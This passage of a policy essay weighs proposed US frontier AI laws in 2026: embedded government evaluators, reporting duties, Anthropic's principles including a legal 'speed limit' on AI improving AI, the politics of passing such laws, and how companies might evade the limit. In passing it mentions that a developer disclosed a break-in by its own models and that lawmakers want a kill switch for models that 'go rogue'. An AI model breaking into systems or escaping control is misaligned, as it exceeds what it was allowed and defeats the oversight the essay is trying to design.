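Placing four evaluators at each of five companies would take 20 people, fewer than the EU's AI Office had in its evaluation unit when enforcement began. It would be hard to find people with the right skills who would accept a government salary while working next to colleagues earning far more. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years can also come to see things the company's way. The American nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors to limit this, and an AI regulator could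 do the same.

### What eighteen months would mean

Each of these systems takes time to set up. The July FRONTIER Act gives the regulator 180 days to write the main rules and gives large developers a year from enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027 and most of its duties began 18 months after enactment, they would take effect in December 2028.

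A lot can change in 18 months. Eighteen months before December 2026, California had not passed its transparency law, Anthropic had not announced Mythos, and no developer had disclosed a break-in by its models. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of cyber task a model can complete has been doubling every three to five months. If that pace continued, the length would grow 12- to 64-fold in 18 months.

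Some delay is useful, as the EU's trouble with its high-risk rules showed. An American regulator would need rules for choosing verifiers before it could license them. But Congress could bring in a duty to report break-ins and an emergency power at once, since the duty requires little more than an address for reports and the power requires an official to use it. Developers could have longer for audits and frameworks, though the framework requirement could still begin well within 18 months because most of the companies concerned already publish frameworks.

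### What the developers want

Anthropic's position has changed several times in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposals. In October it gave lawmakers a draft bill. A spokesperson told AFP that the bill would require testing, public findings, independent evaluation and strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the leaked text much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under existing law.

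Six weeks later Amodei, the company's chief executive, asked for much more. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
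- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block releases, internal use and training through a defined process.
- Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- Further rules moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

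He also wants the law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. OpenAI's plan would also keep liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, but the Institute for Security and Technology complains that the plan states this as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard.

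These positions are more demanding than anything the companies accepted in 2023. But an essay is not binding, and the October draft shows why it is worth comparing a company's principles with the legal text it gives lawmakers.

### Putting a speed limit into law

Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait a set time before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, as cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January.

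The effect of a fixed wait depends on how often developers produce new models. Suppose Larkspur starts work on each model as soon as it finishes the last one. The table shows how much of that work the newest model would be allowed to help with.

| Waiting period | A new model every six months | A new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | 85% |
| 60 days | 67% | 34% |
| 90 days | 51% | 1% |

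The wait slows development more as development speeds up, as a brake on self-improvement should. A 14-day wait is a weak brake. With a 90-day wait, a company that trained a new model every three months would build each one almost entirely with help from older models. It could still sell its newest model during the wait, so the wait would cost it less than a delay in release.

A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, each too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". To prevent this, a law would need to base the wait on the total improvement since the last waiting period. Somebody would also need to check that staff were not using the new model early. Only the company's own records would show that, so the speed limit depends on the embedded evaluators.

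The fifth principle is much less developed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports preparing for it but writes that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Without preparation, Leicht argues, policymakers will choose a flawed version. The main candidate so far, a cap on pretraining loss, has the weaknesses that Kaplan identified.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a domestic slowdown would not be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause AI research and seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He would protect the lead with chip export controls and better security while American companies slowed down. Amodei's plan could work if alignment needs only an extra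 year or two, but these measures could not hold the lead long enough if Lifland is right about the time needed.

### The case against a new regulator

Opponents of a new regulator can point out that the government already tests models through CAISI, which Thierer would put in charge. A new agency would compete with CAISI, the NSA and the companies for the same few experts, and it might spend its first year writing rules while CAISI kept testing. It could also outlast the need for it, since agencies are hard to abolish.

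CAISI has the staff and the agreements but lacks the powers and a secure legal basis. Congress could answer much of the objection by establishing CAISI in statute and giving it a budget and a right of access, instead of creating another body. The three bills already place their regulator in the same department as CAISI.

The case for having no federal rules is weaker than it was in 2025, when the choice was between state laws and nothing. If Congress rejected a statute now, the administration's secret review would remain in place.

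### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Before the November elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks before the new Congress. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce theirs. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the July FRONTIER Act was still with a House committee in September.

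The new majority will control which bills come to a vote, and a spokesperson for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that AI will be a top priority. An outright override of state laws now looks unlikely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats cannot pass a law over the president's objection without many Republican votes. Dropping the override may have made those votes harder to get, because the July bill offered uniform national rules to members who disliked state regulation.

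Experts who spoke to Stanton disagreed about the prospects for federal legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the administration to veto anything Congress enacted. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought that Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction" and might cooperate. Some already have. Maloy is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that has the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

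Cohen's prediction also depends on Trump objecting to regulation as such, although his own administration has withdrawn and delayed models. Trump might accept a licensing law that confirmed its powers to do so. He would have more reason to veto one like the July FRONTIER Act, which would make officials justify each restriction in court and close off the other powers they have been using.
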